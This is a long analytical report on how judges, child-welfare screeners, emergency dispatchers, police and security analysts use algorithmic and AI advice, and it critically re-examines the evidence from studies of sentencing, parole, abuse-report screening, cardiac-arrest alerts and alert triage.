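The model does better in two of these cases but slightly worse if the just sentence is 4 years. The researchers' argument therefore holds only if the judges as a group are about right, or if the model happens to differ from them in the direction of the just sentence.

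The average measures consensus among judges, and judges can agree on something unjust. If every judge adds a year for defendants from a poor neighbourhood, the average includes that year, and a model that leaves it out will look less accurate than one that adds it. The test is also fairly easy to pass, because the average of several judges' sentences will usually be closer to the overall average than one judge's sentence is. A panel of judges could therefore reduce the variation without a model.

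Lower variation would still be a benefit, because people can disagree widely about the same case. In a study described by the University of Cambridge, 54% of candidates given an identical theft case chose a suspended prison sentence, 30% community service, 9% immediate prison and 5% a fine. The prison terms ranged from a few months to several years. But consistent models can share a bias. Sun, Zappala and colleagues gave a mock-jury case to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and found them more consistent than human jurors but still biased.

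Two other Haifa studies used real cases. *Comparing AI and Human judges* (2026) found that models' sentences correlated strongly with those the courts had imposed and were similarly severe overall. Models might therefore help spot unusual sentences, though a sentence may be unusual because the judge noticed something important.

The other study, *Machine Learning Models in Parole Decision-Making*, found that Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini agreed with the human decision in 56% to 68% of 150 parole cases. These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how often the humans granted parole. If they refused it in 60% of cases, a model that always refused would agree with them 60% of the time. The models leaned towards rehabilitation. Agreement rates can't show whether this was a mistake or an improvement, because they use the human decision as the standard.

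### The war-crimes appeal

Other experiments test what influences a model's decision. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated appeal that the legal scholars Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had given to 31 US federal judges. The case came from the international war-crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, and the model had to uphold or reverse the lower court's decision.

The experiment used four versions of the case, which portrayed the defendant either sympathetically or unsympathetically and had a lower court decision that either followed precedent or departed from it. Someone who cared only about precedent would uphold the decision more often when it followed precedent, and equally often for both portrayals of the defendant.

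Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o, but sympathy did not. Law students in the same experiment showed a similar pattern, while judges responded more to sympathy than to precedent. The 31 judges were divided among four versions, with only about eight for each, so the size of these effects is uncertain.

Posner and Saran tried to make GPT-4o behave more like the judges. They asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and explicitly told it to consider sympathy. It sometimes acknowledged the sympathetic facts but then dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

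*The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary that Claude drafted and the researchers edited, treats the model's resemblance to students as a limitation. Experienced judges are presumably better at judging than students are, so a model that resembles the students probably lacks something judges learn. On this view, judges depart from strict rules because they recognise when a rule would lead to injustice.

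The experiment can't establish whether the judges were correcting an unjust rule or were simply kinder to a man they liked. Their experience does not rule out the second explanation. In the bail study by Angelova and colleagues, experience did not distinguish the better judges from the others, and many judges became harsher after hearing about an unrelated violent crime.

The result also provides little evidence about sentencing. A defendant's likeability should rarely affect a ruling on whether a lower court applied the law correctly, but a sentencing judge is supposed to consider the defendant's character and history, so a model that ignored them would be getting the law wrong.

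### Newer models and a simpler legal question

In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran later tested newer models on a more routine problem. A judge in Wyoming or South Dakota must decide which state's law applies to a car accident in Kansas or Nebraska. Sixty-one US federal judges had already answered this question in an experiment by Daniel Klerman and Spamann. Computertrends' *AI jako soudce* gives the results.

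| | Legally correct answers |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| Federal judges | 52% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |

This time, neither the judges nor GPT-5 favoured the more sympathetic side, so sympathy can't explain why the judges departed from the law here. That makes it harder to see all such departures as wise.

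Some of the judges' "errors" may not have been mistakes. The paper defines an error as any departure from the law, according to a passage quoted in a Hacker News discussion, but one of the legal tests was a flexible standard, which allows judges some discretion. The judges followed the law more often under the fixed rule than under the standard, though the difference was not statistically significant. GPT-5 gave the formally correct answer every time under both.

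Commenters in the same discussion also objected that federal judges usually leave technical questions like this to their clerks, so the test measured something many judges rarely do. They added that GPT-5's training data may have included the original experiment.

*Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) examines how people and language models handle conflicts between legal rules and justice. Its six experiments, covering about 50,000 decisions, compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. People balanced the legal rule against the justice of the result. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded the rules when told to decide by what was just.

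Requiring the models to give reasons, or supplying them with precedents, changed their answers little. Asking them to consider sympathy, or to predict what a judge would decide, made them somewhat less rigid, though Posner and Saran had no success with similar prompts. In every version, the models remained far more rigid than people.

How a judge words a request could therefore matter a great deal. Suppose a statute sets a two-year minimum for car theft but allows an exception in unusual circumstances. One judge might ask a model to apply the statute, and another might ask what sentence would be fair. The model could give them opposite advice about the same thief, even if it answers each question consistently. Each judge might then treat the advice as independent support for a view that was already in the question.

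Katz and Zamir also found much less noise in the models' decisions than in people's, but they warn that consistency has drawbacks. One is the loss of the information that disagreement provides. If 100 judges divide 60 to 40 on a legal question, lawyers can see that it is difficult, and appeal courts will hear arguments on both sides. If all 100 use a model that always gives the majority's answer, the question may look settled.

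These findings may not apply to the newest systems. Even GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro date from 2025, and companies have since released stronger models. The results above also show how much models can differ.

In an older test on real bail cases, Llama 3, a model from 2024, made more errors overall than the judge. Ben-Michael and colleagues gave it the PSA inputs for defendants in the Dane County trial and asked it to choose cash bail or release. It recommended unnecessary cash bail substantially more often than the judge imposed it, but there was no clear difference in how often it would have released people who then got into trouble.

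Llama 3 had only a list of 12 characteristics, not a case file, while the judge had a police officer's account of the arrest and heard both lawyers. The prompt also called for cash bail if the risks were "too high", without defining that term. Some of Llama 3's harshness may come from where it set that threshold, as with the PSA's own recommendations.

### Would people defer to an AI's sentence?

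In *AI-Judicial Simulation*, Akdemir, Lim and colleagues (2026) describe "simulated judgments", in which a model helps write the opinion while the judge keeps final control of the reasoning and responsibility for the result. In *Can Doctrine Harness Silicon Law Clerks?*, however, Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kruse (2026) argue that a judge can realistically do only so much to stop an AI clerk from introducing political bias or the parties from manipulating it. They therefore test whether having to reason in terms of established legal doctrine restrains a model as it does human judges.

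Researchers could test reliance directly by giving judges drafts with planted errors and counting how many of the errors remain in the final decisions. They have done this with doctors, whose diagnostic scores fell when ChatGPT's recommendations contained errors. Judges might do better because opposing lawyers can point out mistakes, at least if the lawyers see the draft before the judge adopts it.

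In Japan, laypeople sit with professional judges in serious criminal trials and help decide the sentence. Watamura, Liu and Ioku (2025) ran experiments with laypeople there for *Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials*. They expected people to prefer a human judge's advice when a case called for compassion. In the first experiment, participants read about a woman who had strangled her husband. In one version he had regularly beaten her, and in the other she was fed up with his chronic illness. The second experiment described a man who had killed his mother, either because she was dying of cancer and wanted to die or because she was pressing him to leave the house.

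Participants learned that an experienced judge and an AI trained on many past cases had the same information but disagreed. For half of them, the judge recommended prison and the AI a suspended sentence, and for the other half the recommendations were reversed. All participants then gave their own view on a scale from 1 (suspended sentence) to 8 (prison).

| | Average with mitigating circumstances | Average without |
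|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 (787 people) | 3.43 | 5.20 |
| Experiment 2 (860 people) | 3.64 | 5.98 |

The circumstances mattered a lot, but which adviser recommended prison made no clear difference. Participants showed no preference for the human judge, even in the cases that called for compassion.

This does not mean that they relied on the AI. Swapping the two recommendations would have left the average the same if half of them had followed the judge and half the AI, or if everyone had ignored both. To tell these possibilities apart, the experiment would have needed a group without advice, or one in which the judge and the AI made the same recommendation.

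The main analysis also excluded about half of the original participants because they failed a check on whether they had read the case properly. The remaining participants had read more carefully than average, so they may have been less inclined to rely on any advice. Watamura and colleagues suggest their results support a more positive view of AI in criminal courts, but equal treatment of two advisers is weak evidence for that.

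They also describe an earlier Japanese experiment, by Hayashi and colleagues, about a robbery and killing. Participants did defer to sentencing requests from human experts and an AI, and deferred more to the experts when they asked for a heavier sentence. Laypeople may therefore follow an AI's sentence in some conditions. Neither experiment shows how a professional judge would respond to several pages of legal argument.

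### What courts have done so far

Reports of AI in court range from official systems to one judge's experiment with a chatbot, and few measure AI's effect on decisions. Grolleau, Mungan and Mzoughi list robot judges for small claims in Estonia, AI judges in China and tests of AI sentencing in Malaysia. Estonia's justice ministry, however, said in 2022 that it was not developing a robot judge.

Courts in the Malaysian states of Sabah and Sarawak introduced a sentencing tool in 2020, initially for drug possession and rape. It predates today's chatbots and calculates a recommended sentence from past cases, so it is closer to Virginia's worksheet than to a model that argues for a result. In China, the Supreme People's Court said in 2022 that judges could use AI's output only for reference and that AI must not decide cases. This rule doesn't show how much judges rely on AI in practice. *JudgeGPT*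 (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2026) compares courts' use of AI in China, Brazil and the United States, but it includes court management and services for the public, so a court that uses a lot of AI may not use it for sentencing at all.

Avery (2026) reports that Lord Justice Birss, of the Court of Appeal in England, said in 2023 that he had used generative AI to help draft opinions. In the United States, surveys that Posner cited in his lecture suggest that most federal judges use AI tools in some way, which may mean anything from searching documents to drafting. Posner also described an appeal judge who asked a model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. The judge found the answer helpful, but the court decided the case on other grounds.

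Even open use of AI can cause trouble if nobody knows which decisions it affected. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* (2026) covers an appeal over Texas election law. The trial judge had told the Wall Street Journal about using AI for parts of an election case, but the appeal court could not tell whether the judge meant this one. The court quoted Senator Chuck Grassley's warning that AI "must not be a substitute for legal judgment".

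Grassley had investigated two clearer failures. In July 2025, the federal judges Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi each withdrew an order with serious factual errors. Neals's order included invented quotations, and Wingate's named parties who were not in the case. The judges told Grassley that an intern had used ChatGPT for Neals's order and a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, for Wingate's. Both said the drafts had gone out before the usual checks.

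We can't tell from two cases how often AI errors get into court orders. The errors in these cases were also the easiest kind to find, since the lawyers could check the quotations and names against the original documents. If a draft sentence gave too little weight to the car thief's youth, his lawyer could call it unfair but would have no document to prove it wrong.

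## Does machine advice help people who screen abuse reports and emergency calls?

A defendant can appeal a sentence they think is wrong, but there is usually nobody to object when a hotline screener wrongly dismisses a report about a child. Grimon and Mills note that families often never find out about dismissed reports.

Screeners also work faster than judges and know less about each case. A sentencing judge has a conviction, a presentence report and arguments from two lawyers, while a screener has a few minutes and a caller's account, which may be vague or second-hand. Reading everything on file about the people named in one call could take hours, according to Chouldechova, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues (2018). Emergency dispatchers have even less time, because someone whose heart has stopped needs chest compressions at once. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*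 reports that dispatchers fail to recognise up to 25% of cardiac arrests during the first call.

Screeners get little feedback, and it is lopsided. Rittenhouse and colleagues mention one rare case in which Allegheny County's staff hear how a report ended. After a child dies or nearly dies, they might learn that someone had dismissed an earlier report. Nobody tells them when they were right to leave a family alone. If this feedback affects their decisions at all, it probably makes them investigate more.

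### From the call to the decision

Allegheny County's child welfare hotline records about 15,000 calls a year, according to *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021). When a teacher calls about a hungry nine-year-old boy, the screener reviews the allegation and the family's records, then runs the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. The tool calculates a score for every child in the home but displays only the highest. If the boy has a teenage sister with a long child welfare history, the score on his report may be hers. The screener then recommends investigating or dismissing the report, and a supervisor reviews the recommendation.

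Before the tool existed, the county expected screeners to review the family's records but gave them little guidance on how to use the records and could not check whether they had looked. Screeners and supervisors told Rittenhouse and colleagues that they relied mainly on the child's age and the allegation.

The tool changed which families staff investigated, but not the overall rate of investigation. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* found that staff investigated about 45% of reports both before and after the tool was introduced. Among reports that scored high enough for investigation to be the default, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

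### When the score was wrong

The county later discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so the calculation could leave out a parent's earlier cases. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones staff had seen. Most were the same or close, but some errors were large enough to add or remove the high-risk flag.

Staff overrode 34% of all flags they saw, but 43% of those shown in error. They also compensated for scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, compared with about 30% of the others. When the correct score called for a flag, the investigation rate stayed about the same even when the displayed score was more than 12 points too low.

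These decisions look sensible given what investigators found. Among investigated reports in the same 11-to-15 range, investigators opened a case for services in more than half of those with scores that were too low, compared with 15% of the others.

Staff could have done all this without suspecting a fault. The fault affected the calculation but not the records, so a screener who looked up the family saw the earlier cases that the tool had missed. The staff had also learned to read these records before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people who start the job with a score in front of them would check as carefully.

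The study shows that people can make up for a broken tool, but not whether they can improve on one that works. A score counts as wrong if it differs from the recalculated score, regardless of whether the child was in danger. Angelova and colleagues similarly say that the study cannot measure how discretion affected accuracy. Some scores also differed because records had changed since the call, for example when staff identified a different adult as the perpetrator. If an investigation led to the change, the "correct" score may partly reflect the decision to investigate. De-Arteaga and colleagues think such changes mattered less than the zeros.

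### Did discretion widen the racial gap?

Half of Allegheny's reports involve a Black child, although only 13.5% of residents are Black. Reducing racial bias was a major reason for introducing the tool, according to GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022). That summary is by the researchers who compared staff decisions with what the tool would have decided alone. The county then sent them better data, and they repeated the comparison in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022). The new figures cover reports that the law left to the staff's discretion.

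| | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Tool alone (simulated) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

Part of the last gap comes from how the researchers set up the simulation, which assumes that every child the tool labelled high-risk is investigated. Those children were 58% of the total, a larger share than staff investigated. Investigating more children can widen a gap in percentage points without treating the groups less equally. But the disparity is also larger as a ratio. Black children would have been investigated 1.36 times as often as white children under the tool alone, compared with 1.16 times when staff made the decisions with the tool available.

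The new data also reversed the comparison of accuracy. In the first analysis, the tool alone would have been right for 51.0% of children, and staff using the tool were right for 46.5%. In the second, the figures were 48.4% and 50.4%. Stapleton and colleagues no longer think the data can settle which is more accurate. They also object to the comparison itself, because staff were not trying to predict the outcomes that the tool predicts. A screener concerned with whether a child is safe tonight may be right to dismiss a report even if a court removes the child 18 months later.

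Rittenhouse and colleagues instead compared decisions before and after the tool was introduced. Two of the three researchers disclose that they built it. Before that, staff were 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a report involving a Black child than one involving only white children. The tool reduced this gap by 3.3 points. It also reduced the gap in the share of children living away from home within three months by an estimated 1.7 points, though that estimate is less certain.

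These findings are compatible. Staff using the tool treated Black and white children more alike than the tool alone would have, and somewhat more alike than staff had without it. *Overriding (In)justice* (Riley, 2024) contrasts the first finding with research on courts, where judges' overrides can disadvantage Black defendants.

However, the gap narrowed most among the highest-scoring reports, where it fell by 6 points, or about two-thirds. Investigation is usually the default for these reports, so staff had the least freedom there, which makes their discretion too simple an explanation for the narrowing. Across all reports, the gap shrank sharply in the tool's first year and then partly returned, but the reduction among the highest-scoring reports lasted.

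After the tool was introduced, the share of reports that staff dismissed but that were followed by a child's removal from home within six months fell from 1.5% to 1.2% for white children and from 3.0% to 2.7% for Black children. Rittenhouse and colleagues had no comparison group for this result, so other changes in the county may explain some of the decline.

### A randomised trial in Colorado

The best evidence on whether such a tool protects children comes from a trial covering 4,681 children in a large Colorado county. From November 2020 to March 2022, Grimon and Mills randomly assigned families to have a score available to workers or not. Teams of about five workers met each weekday morning to discuss new reports. They read out the allegation and then, if a score was available, usually looked at it. The score, from 1 to 20, rated the risk that a child would be removed from home. It came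 without a recommendation, and no default decision applied.

Grimon and Mills measured harm from hospital records, which the child-protection agency does not control. Children in the group with scores had about 13 injury-related hospital visits per 100 children, 21% fewer than the 17 per 100 in the group without scores. The margin of error runs from 7 fewer visits per 100 to no change. An index combining six kinds of visit associated with maltreatment was also 0.05 standard deviations lower in the group with scores, and this result is a little more certain. The share of children with extremely high values on the index was 0.6% with scores and 1.5% without, but the researchers had not planned that comparison. They found no clear effect on new reports or removals from home.

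Workers investigated about 30% of reports whether or not the score was available, and the score barely affected which ones. Yet they chose better with the score available, and the children they left alone went on to have fewer worrying hospital visits. Investigators, who did not normally see the score, found injuries in about 11% of the children they visited in the group with scores, compared with 6% in the group without.

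Grimon and Mills examined the notes that teams took during their discussions to find out why the score helped even though workers did not follow it. With a score available, the notes were 4 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and 4 points more likely to include words about timing, such as "new" or "prior". The benefits were almost entirely in complicated cases, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes. The researchers think that a summary of the family's history freed workers to consider how the latest allegation fitted into it.

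This explanation is plausible, but the changes in the notes are small. Seeing any score, high or low, may also have reminded teams to think about the family's history. A trial could separate these effects by showing some teams the score and giving others only a reminder.

The tool may also have made workers less suspicious of some Black families. Without it, Black children with below-average risk scores were 60 percentage points more likely to be the subject of an investigation than other children with similar scores. This difference almost disappeared when workers had the tool. Only 170 children in the trial were Black, so the size of this effect is very uncertain.

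### What the workers knew

The Colorado tool calculated its score without the allegation, so the hungry boy would have had the same score if his teacher had reported a burn instead of unwashed clothes. State law requires an investigation when a caller clearly alleges sexual abuse, even if the family has no history and the score is 1. It prohibits one when the allegation would not count as abuse or neglect, even if the score is 20.

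Workers also knew what the agency had already done. About 30% of children with the highest score had been through an investigation in the previous year, so another visit might achieve little. As with bail, a risk score does not estimate how much the decision would help. A family with a moderate score whose circumstances have just worsened may benefit more from a visit than a family the agency already sees every week.

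Some of this private information came from the call, and some from records that the tool had reduced to a number. Grimon and Mills suggest that the tool's narrow inputs were an advantage, because workers understood that it covered past events and that they had to assess the current situation themselves. They may be right, but they did not test a version that also used the allegation as an input.

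They did estimate what would have happened if the county had simply investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. They assumed that this rule would have done no harm by dismissing children whom workers had investigated. Even with this assumption in its favour, the rule did no better than workers with the tool, unless investigations had implausibly large benefits. The difference was not statistically significant, so the paper's claim that people and algorithm together would outperform automation is stronger than this comparison supports.

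The Colorado county would probably have gained little from copying Allegheny's high-risk default. Among children who scored 20 and were not investigated, later harm was far above average in the group whose workers could not see the scores, but close to average in the group whose workers could. Workers who saw the scores were apparently already finding most of the high-scoring children who needed a visit. But in Allegheny, Rittenhouse and colleagues give the default much of the credit. The two counties differ in too many ways to tell whether a default is generally better, but the Colorado teams discussed each report together, which may have served some of the same purpose.

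### Cardiac arrests in Copenhagen

Copenhagen's emergency service tested a different kind of tool, which analysed the call itself (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021, *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*). Every second, a model estimated the probability of a cardiac arrest from the words spoken so far. If the probability passed a threshold, the model could show an alert on the dispatcher's screen. The dispatchers, who were nurses and paramedics, could follow or ignore it.

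The model processed 169,049 calls, of which 1,110 concerned a confirmed cardiac arrest that ambulance staff had not witnessed.

| | Dispatchers | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiac arrests recognised | 77.5% | 85.0% |
| Other calls correctly ruled out | 99.6% | 97.4% |
| Suspected arrests that were real | 55.8% | 17.8% |

The model found more cardiac arrests, but most of its alerts were false because cardiac arrests were rare among the calls. It caught about 944 of the 1,110 arrests. It also wrongly flagged 2.6% of the nearly 168,000 other calls, which comes to about 4,370 false alarms, or more than four for every arrest it caught.

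Blomberg and colleagues tested a model that detects possible cardiac arrests during emergency calls, with a computer deciding at random whether to show dispatchers each alert. After exclusions, they compared 654 calls about confirmed cardiac arrests. Dispatchers recognised 93.1% of the arrests with the alert and 90.5% without it. With this many calls, the true effect could be anywhere from about 2 percentage points worse to 7 better. Dispatchers took an average of 1.7 minutes to recognise an arrest in both groups, and the share of callers who received instructions for chest compressions hardly differed.

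### Why a good detector changed so little

Dispatchers had little room to improve. The trial included only arrests that the model had detected, and dispatchers recognised 90.5% of these without help, presumably because they were easier than average. The researchers had planned for a difference of ten percentage points, but even perfect recognition would have been an improvement of only 9.5 points.

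The alerts could still have saved time. On average, the model identified a possible cardiac arrest about 20 seconds before dispatchers recognised one, and a delay of that length matters to the patient. Dispatchers also failed to recognise 22 of the 318 arrests for which they received an alert. Blomberg and colleagues blame poor compliance and say they should have trained the dispatchers better.

But the dispatchers had reason to hesitate, since about four in five alerts were false. The tool also did not explain its alerts, as *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* points out, so they could not see which of the caller's words had triggered an alert. Dispatchers who doubt an alert will probably ask whether the patient is awake and breathing normally. They would ask the same thing without an alert, which may be why the alerts saved no time. Like the commissioner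 in Dane County, the dispatchers may also have learned from the tool, and that would hide some of its benefit.

If dispatchers had obeyed every alert over the whole period, they would have recognised 54 more cardiac arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, an increase of 2.7%. That is about 28 extra urgent ambulances for each additional arrest recognised. Obeying every alert makes sense if missing an arrest is more than 28 times as bad as sending an urgent ambulance unnecessarily. Many people would accept that, unless the extra ambulances delayed help for others.

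The contrast with Colorado suggests that a tool's accuracy matters less than whether it tells people something they would not otherwise know. The Colorado score summarised years of records that a team had little time to read. The Copenhagen model mostly gave dispatchers a conclusion they would have reached from the same conversation a few seconds later.

### Officers who rarely change the rating

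In Allegheny, staff overrode about a third of the high-risk flags. Spanish police override VioGén much less often. This national system estimates the risk that a man will attack his partner or former partner again. An officer takes the woman's statement and answers a standard set of questions. The system then calculates a risk level, which determines how much protection she gets. Officers may raise the level but not lower it. The Eticas Foundation, a group that audits algorithms, reported in its *External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) that officers kept the calculated level in about 95% of cases.

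That figure is a good reason to look more closely, but it is not evidence of error. If the rating is too low in five of every 100 cases, an officer who raises exactly those five has an override rate of 5%, and so does an officer who raises five at random and misses nearly every mistake. VioGén officers also answer the questions themselves, so their judgement can affect the rating before there is anything to override. An officer who thinks a threat was serious may record it as serious and then agree with the result.

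The New York Times reported in 2024 on a review of 98 killings of women whom VioGén had assessed. The system had rated 55 of them at negligible or low risk. These counts alone don't show whether the ratings are useful, because that also depends on how many women get each rating. For example, if 90,000 of 100,000 women had low ratings and 55 of them were killed, while 43 of the other 10,000 were killed, the women with higher ratings would have been about seven times as likely to be killed.

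The 55 cases are still the right place to look for automation bias. A reviewer could check whether each woman told the officer about a warning sign that the questions did not cover. If she did, the officer had a reason to raise the level and the power to do so.

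## How do security analysts decide which alerts are real?

A security analyst usually starts with a few lines of data about an account or a computer, whereas a Spanish police officer using VioGén has met the woman whose rating may be too low. Analysts work in security operations centres (SOCs), the teams that watch an organisation's network for attacks. Detection software compares network activity with a set of rules and raises an alert when something matches. First-line analysts, often the most junior people on the team, decide which alerts to close and which to pass to a more experienced colleague.

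### A login from Seattle and Moscow

One common rule flags "impossible travel", when two logins to the same account come from places too far apart for the time between them. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) gives an example with logins from Seattle and Moscow 1.75 hours apart. The cities are about 8,400 km apart, so one person would have to travel at about 4,800 km an hour. In the past 24 hours the account had four successful logins and one failed login from Seattle, and 11 successful and three failed from Moscow. Both connections came through ordinary telecom companies. The software gives a 0% chance that the user was on a VPN, a service that can make a computer in one city appear to be in another.

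An alert showing that one account logged in from Moscow and Seattle less than two hours apart is not enough to establish that somebody has stolen the password, so the analyst looks for context. The account's owner might be on a business trip in Moscow while a computer at home in Seattle logs in automatically. Two colleagues might be sharing the account. A planned security test could also explain the logins if its schedule and the testers' addresses match the alert. If the owner answers the phone in Seattle and has never shared the password, an attack becomes much more likely.

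*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) uses the term "benign trigger" for an alert in which the rule matched correctly but the activity was legitimate. To recognise one, the analyst needs private information about the organisation, because the software made no mistake that recalculating the alert could reveal. If one explanation fits all the logins, the analyst can close the alert. If an explanation is plausible but unchecked, the analyst should investigate, and if no explanation holds up, the analyst should escalate the alert. Escalating a harmless alert wastes a colleague's time, but closing a real one could let an attacker carry on undisturbed, because nobody may look at it again.

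### How many alerts does nobody open?

Reliable figures on how many alerts analysts receive and investigate are hard to find. *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (Fuchs, 2026) says that businesses face more than 3,000 alerts a day and that many organisations leave nearly half uninvestigated. The SANS Institute, the training organisation that published the paper, attributes the "nearly half" to its own 2025 survey. But the survey's published report, *SANS SOC Survey 2025* (Crowley, 2025), gives neither a number of alerts nor a share left uninvestigated. A vendor, TandemTrace, sponsored Fuchs's paper. The "nearly half" figure may be right, but it needs a better source.

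The survey reports that SOCs most often have between two and ten staff. Ten analysts, each working eight hours without a break, could spend ten minutes on each of 480 alerts. With 3,000 alerts, they would have 1.6 minutes for each.

### What false alarms do to the people who check them

The Seattle and Moscow alert comes from an experiment with 52 people recruited at a US university in 2019, partly from computer security courses. Participants played junior analysts and decided whether to escalate each of 50 impossible-travel alerts. They had a guide with typical travel times and a level of concern for each city, but nobody told them how reliable the alerts were or whether their answers were right. One group had 25 false alarms among its 50 alerts, and the other had 43, a rate closer to real working conditions.

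| Median result | 50% false alarms | 86% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Real attacks escalated | 83% | 86% |
| Escalations that were real attacks | 80% | 33% |
| Time for the whole task | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |

The researchers conclude that fewer false alarms would make analysts substantially more accurate. The share of escalations that were right fell from 80% to 33%, but most of that fall would have happened even if both groups had judged alerts in the same way. The first group's figures imply that a typical participant escalated about 83% of real attacks and 21% of false alarms. At those rates, someone who saw seven real attacks and 43 false alarms would escalate about six of the attacks and nine of the false alarms, so only about 39% of the escalations would be right. Both groups also judged about three-quarters of all alerts correctly.

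The extra time may reflect a real change in behaviour. People who distrust an alarm may check it more carefully, or the second group may have seen too few real attacks to learn what one looks like. False alarms may also simply take longer to judge, but the researchers did not test this.

The experiment doesn't rule out that false alarms make people miss attacks. People in the second group escalated an average of 69% of attacks, compared with 78% in the first group, but each person saw only seven real attacks, so chance could easily explain the difference. The researchers also cite an experiment by Sawyer and Hancock in which people became worse at spotting malicious emails when these were very rare.

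### Right answers without good reasons

Unlike the university participants, analysts in a working SOC know the network they monitor. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026) tested 12 full-time analysts at one SOC in German-speaking Europe. Each had 30 minutes to judge six cases taken from the SOC's past alerts, using their normal tools without AI. They had to say whether each alarm was true or false and explain why.

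| What caused the alarm | Real threat? | Correct decisions (of 12) | Valid explanations (of 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned scan by the company's own scanner | No | 12 | 8 |
| Permitted traffic from software developers | No | 11 | 1 |
| Computer contacting a server that controls malware | Yes | 9 | 5 |
| Windows checking its internet connection | No | 9 | 2 |
| Unstable wi-fi connection | No | 9 | 3 |
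| Malicious script on a computer | Yes | 10 | 4 |

The analysts were right in 60 of 72 decisions, or 83%. They were right and gave a valid explanation in only 22, or 31%, although the counts for the six cases add up to 23. The figure in the paper's abstract is 39%, which matches the share of valid explanations among the 57 correct decisions that came with an explanation.

Four of the six alerts were false alarms, so an analyst who dismissed every alert would have scored 67%. The 12 analysts clearly did more than that, since they were right in 19 of 24 decisions about the real threats. But security software had already blocked both threats, and some analysts' explanations only repeated its output. One wrote that the software had recognised a tool as malicious, which an analyst could say about almost any alert.

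Moosmann and colleagues think the analysts mostly relied on intuition, experience or rules of thumb. For example, eleven analysts correctly called the developers' traffic harmless, and some said it just felt normal, but only one gave a valid reason. The others had apparently recognised a familiar pattern without working out why the traffic was safe.

Recognition is fast and, in these cases, was usually right, but attackers can imitate familiar activity. Suppose an intruder takes over a developer's computer and sends out stolen files in traffic that looks much like the developers' usual traffic. An analyst who closes the alert because it feels normal will probably miss the theft, while one who knows which connections the firewall permits for developers, and why, might notice a connection to a new destination.

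The planned scan was easier to reason about because the company's equipment database identified the scanner, which eight analysts used to explain the alarm. In other cases, analysts complained of missing information, though nearly all of it was in the logs or the database. The better performers compared several sources and looked for related activity. Neither confidence nor years of experience was a good predictor of who would explain a case well.

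A poor explanation doesn't prove poor reasoning, because the analysts had about five minutes per case and some may have understood a case but described it badly. Grading the free-text answers also took judgement, and the three graders initially agreed on 82% of them. The paper is inconsistent about the Windows case, which is a false alarm in its table but a true one in a footnote. The study covered only 12 people and six cases at one SOC, so it can't show how common the problem is elsewhere.

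### Giving the investigation a structure

If analysts overlook information that they already have, a checklist might help. Kersten, Beelen and colleagues (2025), in *A Field Study to Uncover and a Tool to Support the Alert Investigation Process*, tested one with four steps. For the Seattle and Moscow login, an analyst would:

1. check what the rule detects and whether it matters for this organisation;
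2. look for other alerts about the same account;
3. find out what the user and their computers normally do;
4. look for evidence of an attack, such as a Moscow address with a history of malicious use.

The researchers first watched five junior analysts, all interns with about three months' experience, carry out 400 investigations while thinking aloud. The analysts looked at the computer's context in 97% of investigations, but did each of the other steps in only about half. One analyst switched back and forth eight times between opening logs and checking whether an address was malicious.

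About a year later, four new interns carried out 36 investigations with a tool that displayed the four steps and filled in some of the information. They checked the rule every time and looked for related alerts in 89% of investigations. They also needed fewer actions to investigate real attacks, but not harmless alerts, where they sometimes kept looking after they had enough evidence to stop.

This study did not measure whether the tool made decisions more accurate, and it compared two small groups of interns a year apart. As evidence on accuracy, Kersten and colleagues cite their earlier experiment, in which following the steps raised the odds of a correct decision by 167%. With that increase, an analyst who would otherwise be right 60% of the time would be right about 80% of the time.

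### When an AI gives the verdict

*2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) reports that 79% of 444 respondents used AI or machine-learning tools, but only 36% had made them part of a defined workflow. Tests in real security operations centers are still small. *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps in a Security Operations Center* (Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou, 2026) reports that an AI assistant cut the time per alert by about 40%, but the test covered only eight alerts, which two of the researchers handled themselves.

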